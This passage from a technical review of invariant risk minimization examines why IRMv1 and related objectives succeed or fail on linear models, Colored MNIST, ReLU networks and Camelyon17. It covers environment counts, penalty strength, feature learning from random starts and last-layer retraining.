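The count of six comes from requiring the same margin in every environment. With up to five environments, the environment-dependent means all have the same projection onto some direction, so a single boundary can separate the classes by the same margin everywhere. A sixth random mean almost never shares that projection. A boundary that only has to classify well in all six environments is much easier to find. Six random means in five dimensions lie on the same side of some plane through the origin with probability 31/32, so ERM is unlikely to stop using the environment-dependent features with six environments.

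AND-mask also came close to the oracle at about six environments, so the number of environments alone does not identify IRM's mechanism. On the scrambled problem, IRMv1 did as well as before, but AND-mask's performance collapsed. IRM's constraint does not depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas AND-mask compares signs coordinate by coordinate.

On problem 1, IRMv1 succeeds with three environments and five environment-dependent features, which looks like too few. But the environments here differ in a single number, the noise level $e^2$. For a linear predictor with weights $a$ on the causes and $b$ on the effects, the gradient in IRMv1's penalty has the form

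$$2\left\{e^2\,Q(a,b)+|b|^2\right\},$$

where $Q$ does not depend on $e$. Two different noise levels force $|b|^2=0$, however many effects there are. This is the algebra of the two-input example with more dimensions, and it agrees with what Aubin and colleagues observed: adding environment-dependent features did not hurt IRMv1 on this problem. The number of environments that IRM needs therefore depends on how the environments differ as well as on how many features vary.

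IGA does worse than ERM on problem 1, and the two-input example shows why. At the $X_1$ predictor, the derivative of the risk with respect to the weight on $X_2$ is $-2e^2$, which is $-2$ in one environment and $-8$ in the other. IGA penalizes this difference, and its penalty is zero only at $a=0$, $b=1$, which ignores the cause and uses the effect. Better optimization would not help, because the objective favors the wrong predictor.

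In Problem 2, by contrast, theory allows success but training fails. The animal features practically determine the label, so a predictor that uses only them can have almost no loss in any environment. Even ERM should find this predictor, given unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. But IRMv1's test errors in the three environments are 43%, 50% and 42%, the same as those of a classifier that uses only the shuffled background. Aubin and colleagues attribute this to the small scale of the animal features, which requires large weights that gradient descent reaches slowly. Adding environments did not make IRMv1 outperform ERM.

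In all the failed runs, Aubin and colleagues chose the method's settings by its error on held-out data from the *training* environments. Using environment-dependent features lowers that error, so this way of choosing settings favors weak penalties. A stronger penalty might have done better in some of these runs.

### A change of scale that reverses the ranking

IRMv1 passes only Problem 1, and even that result is fragile. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, varied the size of the true coefficients in a regression of this kind. They drew the coefficients from a zero-mean Gaussian with a scale of 0.35 or 0.1, and tested each scale in four settings, with and without a hidden common cause and under two noise patterns. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings at a scale of 0.35 but lost in all four at 0.1.

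The linear theory does not explain this reversal. In the two-input example with $Y=sX_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=sY+\text{noise}$, IRM's constraint still forces the weight on $X_2$ to zero for any $s$, and the best remaining predictor is $sX_1$. However, $s$ does change how much ERM loses. At $s=1$, ERM's error was $0.08e^2+0.51$, compared with $e^2$ for the invariant predictor. At $s=0.1$, ERM's error is about $0.95e^2+0.06$, because $X_2$ contains so little information about $Y$ that ERM gives it little weight. IRM can then improve on ERM by almost nothing, so a slightly imperfect IRM solution is enough to make it perform worse than ERM.

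Xiao and Madhyastha also suspect a problem with the solution. IRMv1 measures each environment's gradient at a fixed multiplier of 1, and they observe that its results deteriorate as the true coefficients move away from that size. They add that a badly tuned $\lambda$ can leave training in a poor local minimum. ERM did not cause the reversal, because gradient training of ERM matched the exact least-squares solution. Their experiments do not separate the possible causes, but they show that an invariance objective can fail in a linear model for reasons the failure theorems do not cover.

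### Colored MNIST

The standard first step from linear models to networks is Colored MNIST, in which the digit's shape is the invariant feature and its color the environment-dependent one. Arjovsky and colleagues choose the color only after flipping a quarter of the labels, so color predicts the training labels better than shape does, and any method that minimizes only training error will prefer it. Their accuracies, averaged over ten runs, stand here beside two calculated reference points:

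| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Color only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that color and shape together allow, so the network had memorized some of the flipped labels. IRMv1's test accuracy is six points below the grayscale network's. Arjovsky and colleagues looked at how often the label is positive for each value of the network's output. For the IRM network, this relation varied less across environments than for the ERM network, but it still differed at extreme outputs, which they suspect is because few examples fall there.

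This success agrees with the linear environment count if color counts as a single environment-dependent feature. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* gives this inference some support by pointing out that a colored image contains exactly the information in the uncolored digit plus one bit for the color. But color is not Gaussian, and its variance given the label differs between the environments (0.64 and 0.36, if the colors are coded as ±1), so the general guarantee requires three environments. The two-bit model, which fits the task better, has no harmful extra solution here for squared loss. Both analyses therefore make success plausible, so the original Colored MNIST cannot test a prediction of failure.

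Kamath and colleagues looked for a failure of IRMv1 that the two-bit model predicts by training networks with two hidden layers on variations of Colored MNIST. The two inputs in the two-bit model are interchangeable apart from their flip rates, so it should make no difference whether shape or color is the invariant feature. In the networks, however, the failure was hard to see when shape was invariant and more evident when color was. Networks learn color more easily than shape, and the two-bit model doesn't include that difference.

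*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) tested IRMv1 on extended versions of Colored MNIST and found that it does better when the correlation between color and label varies more widely across the training environments. The threshold theorem does not predict this, because with unlimited data even a tiny difference between environments violates an exact constraint.

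A penalty of finite strength behaves differently. Take a predictor that uses only color, with labels coded as ±1 and half the squared error as the loss. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the best pooled coefficient is 0.7, and the gradients that IRMv1 penalizes are $+0.07$ and $-0.07$. At 75% and 95%, the best coefficient is the same but the gradients are twice as large, so the penalty is four times as large. At a given $\lambda$, IRMv1 therefore pushes much harder against color in the second case.

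Success on Colored MNIST does not extend to every task of this kind. Guo, Zhang and colleagues find in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can drop sharply when the environment-dependent features are strongly correlated with the label, which they call strong Λ spuriousness.

### A formula for how much a feature is used

Many explanations can fit a model's accuracy on Colored MNIST because it is a single number. A more demanding test is to predict how a model's use of a feature changes as the penalty grows. Wang and colleagues (2026) predict this change for the miniature two-layer model, then check whether the same patterns appear in networks.

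The model multiplies a single feature $X$ by a first-layer weight $w$ and a second-layer weight $\theta$. The product $\beta=w\theta$ is the feature's *loading*, which measures how strongly the output responds to it. Up to a constant, training minimizes the sum of the prediction loss, weight decay and the environment penalties:

$$\left(\frac{m}{2}\beta^2-a\beta\right)+\frac{\mu}{2}\left(w^2+\theta^2\right)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lambda_2w^2+\lambda_4\beta^2\right).$$

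As in the earlier formula for $\lambda_c$, $a$ measures how well the feature predicts (it is the average of $X$ times the label), $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\gamma$ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment. The new symbol $m$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the loading, which for squared error is the average of $X^2$. The penalties on $w^2$ and on the squared loading have strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$, respectively.

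At a minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

$$(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)\,w=\theta\,\big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big),\qquad \mu\,\theta=w\,\big(a-(m+\lambda_4\gamma)\beta\big).$$

Multiplying the two equations and canceling $w\theta$ leaves one equation for the loading, with the solution

$$|\beta|=\frac{\left[\,|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\right]_+}{m+\lambda_4\gamma},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

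With $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.1$ and $\gamma=m=1$, the loading without a penalty is $0.5-0.1=0.4$. The square root grows with $\lambda_2$ and reaches 0.5 at $\lambda_2=2.4$, so the model stops using the feature. With $\lambda_2=0$ and $\lambda_4=9$, the loading is $0.4/10=0.04$, and no finite $\lambda_4$ brings it to zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the predicted critical value of $\lambda_2$ by training the miniature model at many penalty strengths and extrapolating to the point where the loading vanishes. They did not use the formula to choose the range or the fit. Of 52 configurations, 28 passed the quality checks, and the 20 that they plot follow the predicted values. The other 24 had too few usable points near the transition, so they are not counterexamples, but almost half the attempts gave no measurement even in a model with two weights.

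### The path predicted for IRM

IRMv1's penalty acts on the product $w\theta$. With half the squared error as the loss, it is the average over environments of

$$\left(-c_e\beta+q_e\beta^2\right)^2=c_e^2\beta^2-2c_eq_e\beta^3+q_e^2\beta^4,$$

where $c_e$ and $q_e$ are the values of $a$ and $m$ in environment $e$. For small loadings the first term dominates, so IRMv1 shrinks a feature without ever removing it completely. The second term has the opposite sign. Because of it, Wang and colleagues predict that the loading may not fall steadily as $\lambda$ grows, and that it may drop sharply at large $\lambda$.

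Both effects appear if we continue the numerical example with two environments and $q_e=1$. The penalty is low near zero loading and near the ordinary regression coefficient, where rescaling the output would also bring little improvement.

- Suppose $c_e$ is 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the loading *rises* from 0.40 toward 0.48. Weight decay had held it below the regression coefficient of 0.5, and the penalty pushes it back up. Above $\lambda\approx30$, a loading near zero gives a lower objective, but gradient training that starts from the ERM solution would have to cross a hump to get there.
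- Suppose instead that $c_e$ is 0.3 and 0.7. The loading now falls slowly from 0.40 to about 0.31. At $\lambda\approx8.5$ the hump disappears, and the loading drops to about 0.12. After that it shrinks gradually.

This gives a second possible reason for Choe and colleagues' result. When the environments differ more, the penalty is larger and also less likely to trap the model at a high loading.

### From two layers to ReLU networks

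For the comparison with networks, Wang and colleagues generated data in four environments, with one stable feature, one environment-dependent feature and four features of pure noise. The environment-dependent feature's relation to the label has the opposite sign in the test environments. Under the threshold theorem, four environments are enough for one such feature, so the experiment tests predictions about penalty strength and not about the number of environments.

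Even in the miniature model, the amount of data matters. Mean matching, one of the objectives, penalizes differences between environments in the average value of the learned features. The stable feature has the same true average in every environment, but its sample averages differ by chance, so mean matching treats it as slightly sensitive to the environment. Its measured $\gamma$ was 0.0286 with 256 samples per environment and 0.00053 with 8,192.

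With these values and $a=0.6$ and $\mu=0.2$, the formula predicts that the model should lose the *stable* feature at a penalty strength of about 56 with 256 samples and about 3,000 with 8,192. In both cases, it should lose the environment-dependent feature at a strength below 1. The range of useful penalties is thus about fifty times wider with the larger sample. The stable feature also degraded at a weaker penalty with 256 samples in the actual runs.

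Wang and colleagues then trained ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, on the data with 8,192 samples per environment. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 32 units. Since a network has no single weight per feature, they measured loading as the average size of the output's derivative with respect to each input.

The paths kept their qualitative shape. Mean matching suppressed the environment-dependent feature at a finite penalty strength, while V-REx reduced it gradually but not completely. The transitions occurred at different penalty strengths, and the paths behaved differently at large penalties, where they also varied from one network to another.

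Some of the shift in scale may come from weight decay rather than depth. The network with one hidden layer used a weight decay of 0.2, and the deeper ones used 0.05. For a feature with $a=0.8$, like the environment-dependent one here, the two-layer linear formula predicts that this reduction raises the critical strength about fourfold. An experiment with equal weight decay would show how much of the shift the formula doesn't explain.

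A smaller experiment, intermediate between the linear model and the ReLU networks, used eight inputs and a single smooth unit. Near the critical penalty strength, the time training took to settle grew in inverse proportion to the distance from that strength, as predicted. The scaling law therefore held in this network, but Wang and colleagues located the critical strength by measuring the trained network, not by predicting it from theory.

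### Digits with a marker in the corner

The last step is a task built from MNIST, with labels that follow the same rule as in Colored MNIST. The environment-dependent feature is a bright marker in the upper left corner. It predicts the label well in four training environments, but its relation to the label is reversed in the test environments. The network has two hidden layers of 390 ReLU units.

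Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, all four environments contain the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the marker differs. In the second, every environment has its own images, matched for digit and overall appearance. The second version is closer to real data, where different hospitals, for example, have different patients.

Scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a model that used the digit perfectly would score 0.75 in the test environments. The marker response is the change in output when the marker appears, relative to ERM. The Fishr objective penalizes differences between environments in the variance of per-example gradients.

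| Images | Objective and penalty strength | Marker response | AUC for the true digit class | AUC in test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | Mean matching, 10⁶ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx, 3 × 10⁴ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Different | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, 10³ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, 10⁶ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
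| Different | Fishr, 10⁷ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

With identical images, several objectives remove the marker almost completely and keep the digit, as the theory predicts for a stable feature with no sensitivity to the environment. IRM does worse because it damages the digit information earlier along its path. With different images, the same objectives no longer separate the two features cleanly. Increasing Fishr's penalty tenfold reduces the marker response from 0.150 to 0.013, but digit recognition also declines and the test score does not improve.

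The linear account could explain the difference, because separate images make the stable feature look slightly environment-dependent, as the small samples did in the miniature model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second version also has only a quarter as many images per environment (10,840 instead of 43,370), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using separate images.

The formula also does not predict the penalty strengths in the table, which range from a thousand to ten million. Some of that spread comes from how each penalty is scaled; mean matching, for example, divides by the 390 hidden units. Predicting the rest would require the network's counterparts of $a$, $m$ and $\gamma$, but Wang and colleagues compare the MNIST paths with their theory only qualitatively.

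## Does it change the result that a network learns its own features?

The linear proofs find the lowest-risk predictor among those that satisfy an invariance condition, and they assume every feature is available from the start. A network, however, starts with small random weights that compute almost nothing useful, and it has to learn each feature through gradient training. The predictors a penalty can select from therefore depend on which features the network has already learned.

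### Features grow at different speeds

A simplified version of Colored MNIST has two inputs, shape and color, each coded as ±1. Over the pooled training environments, the product of shape and label averages 0.5, and that of color and label averages 0.7. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives shape a weight of 0.29 and color a weight of 0.60, and a linear analysis of ERM needs only these final weights.

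Now suppose each feature's weight is the product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight, as in the miniature model of Wang and colleagues, and all four weights start at 0.01. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the same feature's weight in the other layer, so both products grow exponentially at first, at rates proportional to 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for color. The color product soon becomes much larger. When it first reaches 0.60, the shape product is only about 0.09, less than a third of its final value.

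With more training, shape catches up. But a penalty that takes effect before then acts on a network that has learned color and barely learned shape. In the extreme case, if both of a feature's weights are exactly zero, they get no gradient and stay at zero, however useful the feature would be.

### What ERM learns in a two-layer network

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze this kind of learning under ERM and IRMv1. Their data model is the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues in the form of a simple image with two patches. The first patch is

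$$x_1=y\,s_1\,v_1+y\,s_2\,v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are vectors at right angles. The random signs $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $-1$ with the two-bit model's flip probabilities, $\alpha$ and $\beta_e$, so $v_1$ is the invariant feature and $v_2$ the environment-dependent one. The second patch is Gaussian noise at right angles to both vectors.

The small convolutional network has two groups of $m$ filters, each applied to both patches. A second layer sums their outputs with weights of $+1/m$ for one group and $-1/m$ for the other. Training changes only the filters. Chen and colleagues measure feature learning by how far the filters move along $v_1$ and $v_2$.

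Their first theorem, on ERM with two environments, assumes an identity activation function, a large sample, and suitably small initial weights, noise and step size. It also assumes that both features predict the label and that the environment-dependent one predicts it better on average ($\alpha>(\beta_1+\beta_2)/2$). Under these conditions, both features grow and converge, and the environment-dependent feature grows more at every step. ERM therefore learns the invariant feature even when it relies more on the environment-dependent one.

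For the flip rates of Colored MNIST ($\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.1$ and $0.2$) and unlimited data, their equations for the converged weights give shape a weight of $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ in the network's output and color a weight of $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$. The optimal invariant predictor gives shape the same weight, so ERM differs from it only by also using color.

### Why a strong penalty can stop learning at the start

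According to the second theorem, when IRMv1 is used without pretraining, a strong penalty drives the penalized gradients to nearly zero while the network learns neither feature. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for any number of training environments and call the result a fundamental limitation of training with IRMv1 alone.

The conditions are more specific than that summary suggests:

- **Activation.** It may be nonlinear, but it must be smooth, which excludes ReLU.
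- **Width.** The number of filters $m$ must be at least of order $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability with which the theorem may fail.
- **Initialization.** The standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the initial weights must lie below a bound that shrinks with the input dimension and with the square of the width.
- **Penalty strength.** $\lambda$ must be at least $1/(\sigma_0E^{3/2})$ for $E$ environments, so smaller initial weights call for a stronger penalty.

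A short calculation explains the failure without the convolutional network. Suppose the outputs $f(x)$ are still small, and let $p_e$ be the average of $y\,f(x)$ in environment $e$. For the logistic loss, the risk is about $\log 2-p_e/2$, and the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes is about $-p_e/2$. The environment's contribution to the objective is then

$$\log 2-\frac{p_e}{2}+\frac{\lambda p_e^2}{4},$$

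which is smallest at $p_e=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, the output can therefore hardly begin to agree with the label before the penalty stops it.

In the two-feature case, $p_e$ is 0.5 times the shape weight plus $(1-2\beta_e)$ times the color weight. Setting $p_e=1/\lambda$ in both environments gives a color weight of 0 and a shape weight of 0.0002. These weights are a local minimum of the objective, with a total loss of 1.39. The invariant predictor, with a shape weight of 1.10, has zero penalty and a total loss of 1.12.

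Gradient training cannot easily get from one to the other because IRMv1 penalizes underconfidence. With a shape weight between 0 and 1.10, predictions are as accurate as they can be but underconfident, so scaling them up would lower the loss in every environment. The penalty peaks at a shape weight of about 0.52, where it adds about 82 to the objective, while the gain beyond the peak is only 0.26. For predictors that use shape alone, such a barrier exists once $\lambda$ exceeds about 16.

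This failure differs from the one in the threshold theorem, where IRM selects a predictor that uses environment-dependent features because there are too few environments to rule it out. Here, the right predictor satisfies the constraint and has a lower objective value, but training never reaches it. Adding environments does not help, because each one only adds another condition $p_e=1/\lambda$, and the same tiny shape-only predictor satisfies them all.

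The calculation also shows that the local minimum exists for any number of environments, whereas the theorem's proof covers only two. The theorem's bounds on training time and initial weights involve the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row per environment, which Chen and colleagues build from the environments' average feature vectors. These vectors all lie in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so with three or more environments the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound on training time becomes infinite.

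### What changes after pretraining

If ERM has already converged, IRMv1 starts on the other side of the barrier. Chen and colleagues prove that the next gradient step then increases the weight on the invariant feature and decreases the weight on the environment-dependent one. The proof assumes an identity activation, a large enough sample and the two training environments of Colored MNIST.

The penalty lowers the color weight from 1.73 about twice as fast as it raises the shape weight from 1.10. The shape weight was already correct at 1.10, so raising it at first overshoots, and the useful part of the step is the decrease in the color weight. The result covers only a single step, so simulation is needed to find out whether training ends at the invariant predictor. Chen and colleagues ran one with 2,500 examples per environment, initial weights of scale 0.01 and a penalty strength of $10^8$.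 Without pretraining, neither feature developed. After pretraining, the invariant feature grew and the other one shrank.

According to a companion result, if pretraining has left the invariant feature almost unlearned, IRMv1 shrinks that feature further, so the penalty cannot make up for what ERM failed to learn. This result is narrower than it sounds, for two reasons.

First, the penalty's effect on shape depends on how large the color weight has grown. With a shape weight of zero and a color weight of 1, the first IRMv1 step pushes the shape weight below zero if $\lambda$ exceeds about 8. But if the color weight has reached 1.73, the best value for a predictor that uses color alone, the same step increases the shape weight. The effect changes direction at a color weight of roughly 1.55.

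Second, ERM never produces the required starting point in this network with these flip rates. Because the second layer is fixed, features do not grow exponentially, and the shape weight stays at about 60% to 70% of the color weight throughout. A large gap between the weights would need another cause, such as the two trainable layers in the opening example or a feature that is harder to compute. Chen and colleagues mention that networks tend to learn simple features first and that particular architectures have biases.

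### How much the starting point matters in trained networks

The most direct evidence predates the theorem. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, trained networks on Colored MNIST with nine methods for generalizing to new environments, including IRMv1, V-REx, IGA and Fishr. They pretrained with ERM for 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data) and tried five penalty strengths. Without pretraining, all nine methods failed at every strength, even though Zhang and colleagues chose the settings and stopping time by test accuracy.

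They then compared different starting points. In the table below, "rich" features come from a procedure called Bonsai, described later, and "frozen" means the penalty could change only the classifier on top of those features. A network trained without color reached 72.1%.

| Objective | Random start | ERM start | Rich start | Rich start, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
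| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| IGA | 51.8% | 50.7% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Fishr | 53.9% | 69.2% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

IRMv1 gains 15 points from the first column to the second with the same two training environments and the same architecture, so too few environments cannot be the reason it fails in the first column. IRMv1's original success on this task also followed a period of nearly ordinary training, because Arjovsky and colleagues kept the penalty weak early on. Zhang and colleagues regard such schedules as comparable to an ERM start.

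They explain the failures from a random start with the two-bit model, using squared error. The penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx are both low when all outputs are near zero, as they are after random initialization. For IRMv1, this agrees with the calculation above but doesn't fully explain an accuracy of 54%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, so a shape weight of 0.0002 would give 75% if nothing else contributed. In a real network, random outputs left over from initialization can easily outweigh such a small signal.

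A low penalty at zero does not fully explain why V-REx fails. Any predictor that uses shape alone has the same risk in both environments, so the V-REx penalty stays at zero along a path from the zero predictor to the invariant one. In the two-bit model, V-REx could follow that path. Zhang and colleagues also describe long, narrow ravines in the objective, where gradient descent makes slow progress, and these may better explain the failure. Similar test scores can thus have different causes, even among objectives that fail from the same starting point.

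### More pretraining is not always better

In the two-layer theory, longer pretraining brings the invariant feature closer to its full weight, so Chen and colleagues expect the later penalty to work better. Zhang and colleagues' networks did not consistently follow this pattern. Some pretraining helped, but too much could reduce test accuracy by more than 20%, and the best amount differed between methods. Chen and colleagues stopped ERM early on Colored MNIST to prevent overfitting, and they observed that ERM can forget learned features if training continues. Their theorem does not include this forgetting, since both features keep growing until they converge.

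Starting from a good solution doesn't guarantee that training will preserve it either. Zhang and colleagues initialized networks with the solution learned from images without color, then applied six of the methods, each at its strongest penalty. Test accuracy fell as the networks came to rely on color. They suggest that the constraint may have other solutions that use color, as in the examples of Kamath and colleagues, or that the penalty may be too weak to enforce the constraint.

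Neither reason works in the two-feature calculation. At $\lambda=100{,}000$, the strongest penalty they used for IRMv1, the objective has a minimum next to the invariant predictor, and the color weight there is only about 0.002. Training that starts beside that minimum should barely increase the color weight. The drift more likely depends on something the two-feature model leaves out, such as a finite training set or the many ways a network can combine shape and color.

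### Supplying the features separately

If missing features are the problem, supplying them should help. Bonsai supplies them in rounds. It first trains a network with ERM and divides the examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains a new network to minimize the worse of the two groups' errors, so the new network cannot rely on the first one's features alone. After one or more such rounds, Bonsai trains a final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, which forces it to represent all their features.

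On Colored MNIST, training with any of the four penalties in the table on frozen Bonsai features comes within about three points of the accuracy of the network trained without color. ERM on the same features reaches only 35.6%, because they still encode color, which predicts the training labels better than digit shape does. So the features are necessary here but not sufficient, and the invariance objective is also needed to select shape over color.

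Chen and colleagues propose a related method, FeAT, which looks for new features in the misclassified examples while it continues to train on the examples that earlier rounds got right. They compared the sources of features on the original Colored MNIST and on a version in which shape predicts the label better than color does. The test accuracies of IRMv1 were:

| Features given to IRMv1 | Color more predictive | Shape more predictive |
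|---|---|---|
| ERM, not frozen | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| ERM, frozen | 59.8% | 73.8% |
| Bonsai, frozen | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| FeAT, frozen | 70.6% | 82.3% |
| Network trained without color | 72.0% | 86.6% |

The differences between the frozen rows support the claim that feature quality limits IRMv1. The first two rows complicate the further claim that invariance objectives rarely learn new features, because letting IRMv1 update the ERM features adds 7.5 points in one version and 3 in the other. The penalty phase therefore improves the features, but it could do so by learning new ones or by reshaping old ones. IGA, however, does worse on the original task when the features can change (51.2%) than when they cannot (62.4%).

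Extra rounds can also reduce accuracy. On the original task, FeAT's test accuracy was 11% after the first round, 71% after the second and 10% after the third, by which time the network had lost much of what it had learned. FeAT therefore checks whether the network has kept its old features and stops if it has not.

### Hospital images

Camelyon17 is a data set of tissue images in which the task is to detect tumors. The networks train on three hospitals and face a fourth in the test. Both groups ran ERM, IRMv1 and V-REx from several sets of features:

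| Experiment | Starting features | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ERM | 66.6% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | ERM | 74.3% | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Bonsai | 74.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | FeAT | 77.8% | 78.0% | 75.1% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, better features add about 10 points and the choice of objective adds nothing. This differs from Colored MNIST, where ERM failed on the same kind of features. It suggests that the networks on Camelyon17 mainly lacked useful features and had less need for a penalty to choose among them. If so, a tie between IRMv1 and ERM on these images is weak evidence about whether three hospitals are enough to identify the invariant features.

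The size of the gain is uncertain. With ERM features, the standard deviation of accuracy across repetitions was 6 to 10 points in both sets of experiments. Chen and colleagues found no clear advantage for Bonsai, while FeAT raised average accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a third Bonsai round reduced ERM's accuracy from 78.2% to 72.9%, and they note that the third round's features predict less well.

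### Is the two-layer theory any closer to deep networks?

This theory arguably replaces one toy model with another. It has two features at right angles, each confined to a single direction, and a fixed second layer. The ERM theorem and both results about pretraining use the identity activation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes the network a linear model with redundant weights. They also list feature difficulty and network capacity among the influences their analysis leaves out.

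The objection is right that the failure near zero does not come from nonlinearity or depth, since it appears in a linear predictor with two weights. The linear failure theorems do not cover it because they assume a global optimum, but a linear analysis that followed gradient training from small weights would reveal it. The term "feature learning" therefore refers partly to the path that training takes.

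The calculation near zero assumes only small outputs, the logistic loss and the form of the IRMv1 penalty, so it applies regardless of the angle between features or the number of layers. The barrier further out is less general. A flexible network could, in principle, make fully confident, correctly calibrated predictions for a few images and output zero for all others. That predictor has no IRMv1 penalty, and the network could extend it to more images without crossing the barrier, a path the two-feature model cannot represent. The failures from random starts on Colored MNIST suggest that gradient training does not find this path there, but they do not rule out that it could in other networks.

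Wang and colleagues (2026) include the collapse of all features among the possible results of a strong penalty, but they study the states where training settles and deliberately leave out feature discovery.

The claim that more environments do not prevent this failure also rests only on theory so far. The Colored MNIST experiments all used two training environments, and the hospital experiments used three. A direct test would be to train IRMv1 from random weights with two, five and twenty environments, then repeat each run after ERM pretraining. If the account above is right, the runs from random weights should fail regardless of the number of environments, and any benefit from extra environments should appear only after pretraining.

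## Can the linear analysis be applied to the last layer of a trained network?

When the feature extractor is frozen, training only fits a linear classifier to a list of numbers for each image (2,048 in a ResNet-50, a widely used image network). The linear proofs cover this setting if these frozen features take the place of the input $x$. If the extractor has already undone the nonlinear part of the map from underlying features to pixels, the threshold theorem should apply directly to the last layer. This is the strongest argument for extending the linear analysis to deep networks, but it requires the frozen features to contain what a good classifier needs and to be arranged roughly as the linear-Gaussian model assumes.

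### A last layer that has seen the test environment

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who had earlier proved the threshold theorem, tested whether ordinary features are good enough. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments of datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite for generalization to unseen environments, and froze its features. They then trained a new last layer on data from both the training environments and the test environment, which they call "cheating", and evaluated it on other images from the test environment.

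This last layer was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained with the same access to the test environment, and sometimes exceeded it, though on a few environments it was about 5 points worse. The same procedure did not work reliably on pretrained features without fine-tuning. A linear classifier with enough features can fit almost anything, but the pretrained network has just as many features, so their number alone does not explain the result. It does play some part, since the advantage over ordinary ERM shrank when Rosenfeld and colleagues substantially reduced the number of features.

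They conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features and that the main difficulty is finding a robust linear classifier on top of them. But the experiment shows only what a last layer can do with data from the test environment. It doesn't show whether the training environments alone determine the right last layer, and in the linear model, a good last layer can exist even when they don't.

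Take environments A, B and C from the earlier example, with their two environment-dependent features and an invariant feature of mean 0.5. Add a third environment-dependent feature with mean 0 in A and B and mean 2 in C. In A and B this feature is pure noise, so nothing there gives a reason to use it. The predictor that IRM ranked above the invariant one on A and B ignores it and is right 43% of the time in C. If the last layer can also train on C, it can use the score

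$$z_c+\tfrac23\left(z_{e,1}+z_{e,2}+2z_{e,3}\right),$$

which is right 83% of the time in A, 77% in B and 83% in C.

Access to C adds 40 points without any change to the features, while IRM on A and B still fails as the theorem predicts. The accurate classifier isn't invariant either. It gets most of its signal from environment-dependent features that agree in these three environments but might not in a fourth. A classifier that used only the invariant feature would be right just 69% of the time.

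The same thing can happen whenever the environment-dependent features outnumber the training environments. If their means are linearly independent, some combination of the features has the same mean in all the training environments and in the test environment. A large gain from test data can therefore occur under the conditions where the theorem predicts failure. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that sufficient features need not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

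### Invariance objectives on frozen features

A closer test of the theory is to withhold the test data and apply invariance objectives to the frozen features. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this on four datasets. Besides ERM and IRM, they ran GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever environment has the highest loss, and a version of ERM that gives less weight to examples from large environments. DARE is their own method. Averaged over the choice of test environment, the accuracies were:

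| Dataset | Training environments | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | Reweighted ERM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 3 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 3 | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 3 | 77.9% | 77.6% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 5 | 40.1% | 42.0% | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

When the whole network is trained, IRM and GroupDRO do much worse than ERM on DomainNet, by 5 to 10 points in some environments. On frozen features, IRM does about 2 points better than ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that these methods may learn worse features or be harder to optimize in a deep network, and that any benefit comes from finding a better linear classifier. If so, the linear analysis applies to the last layer, where the benefit arises.

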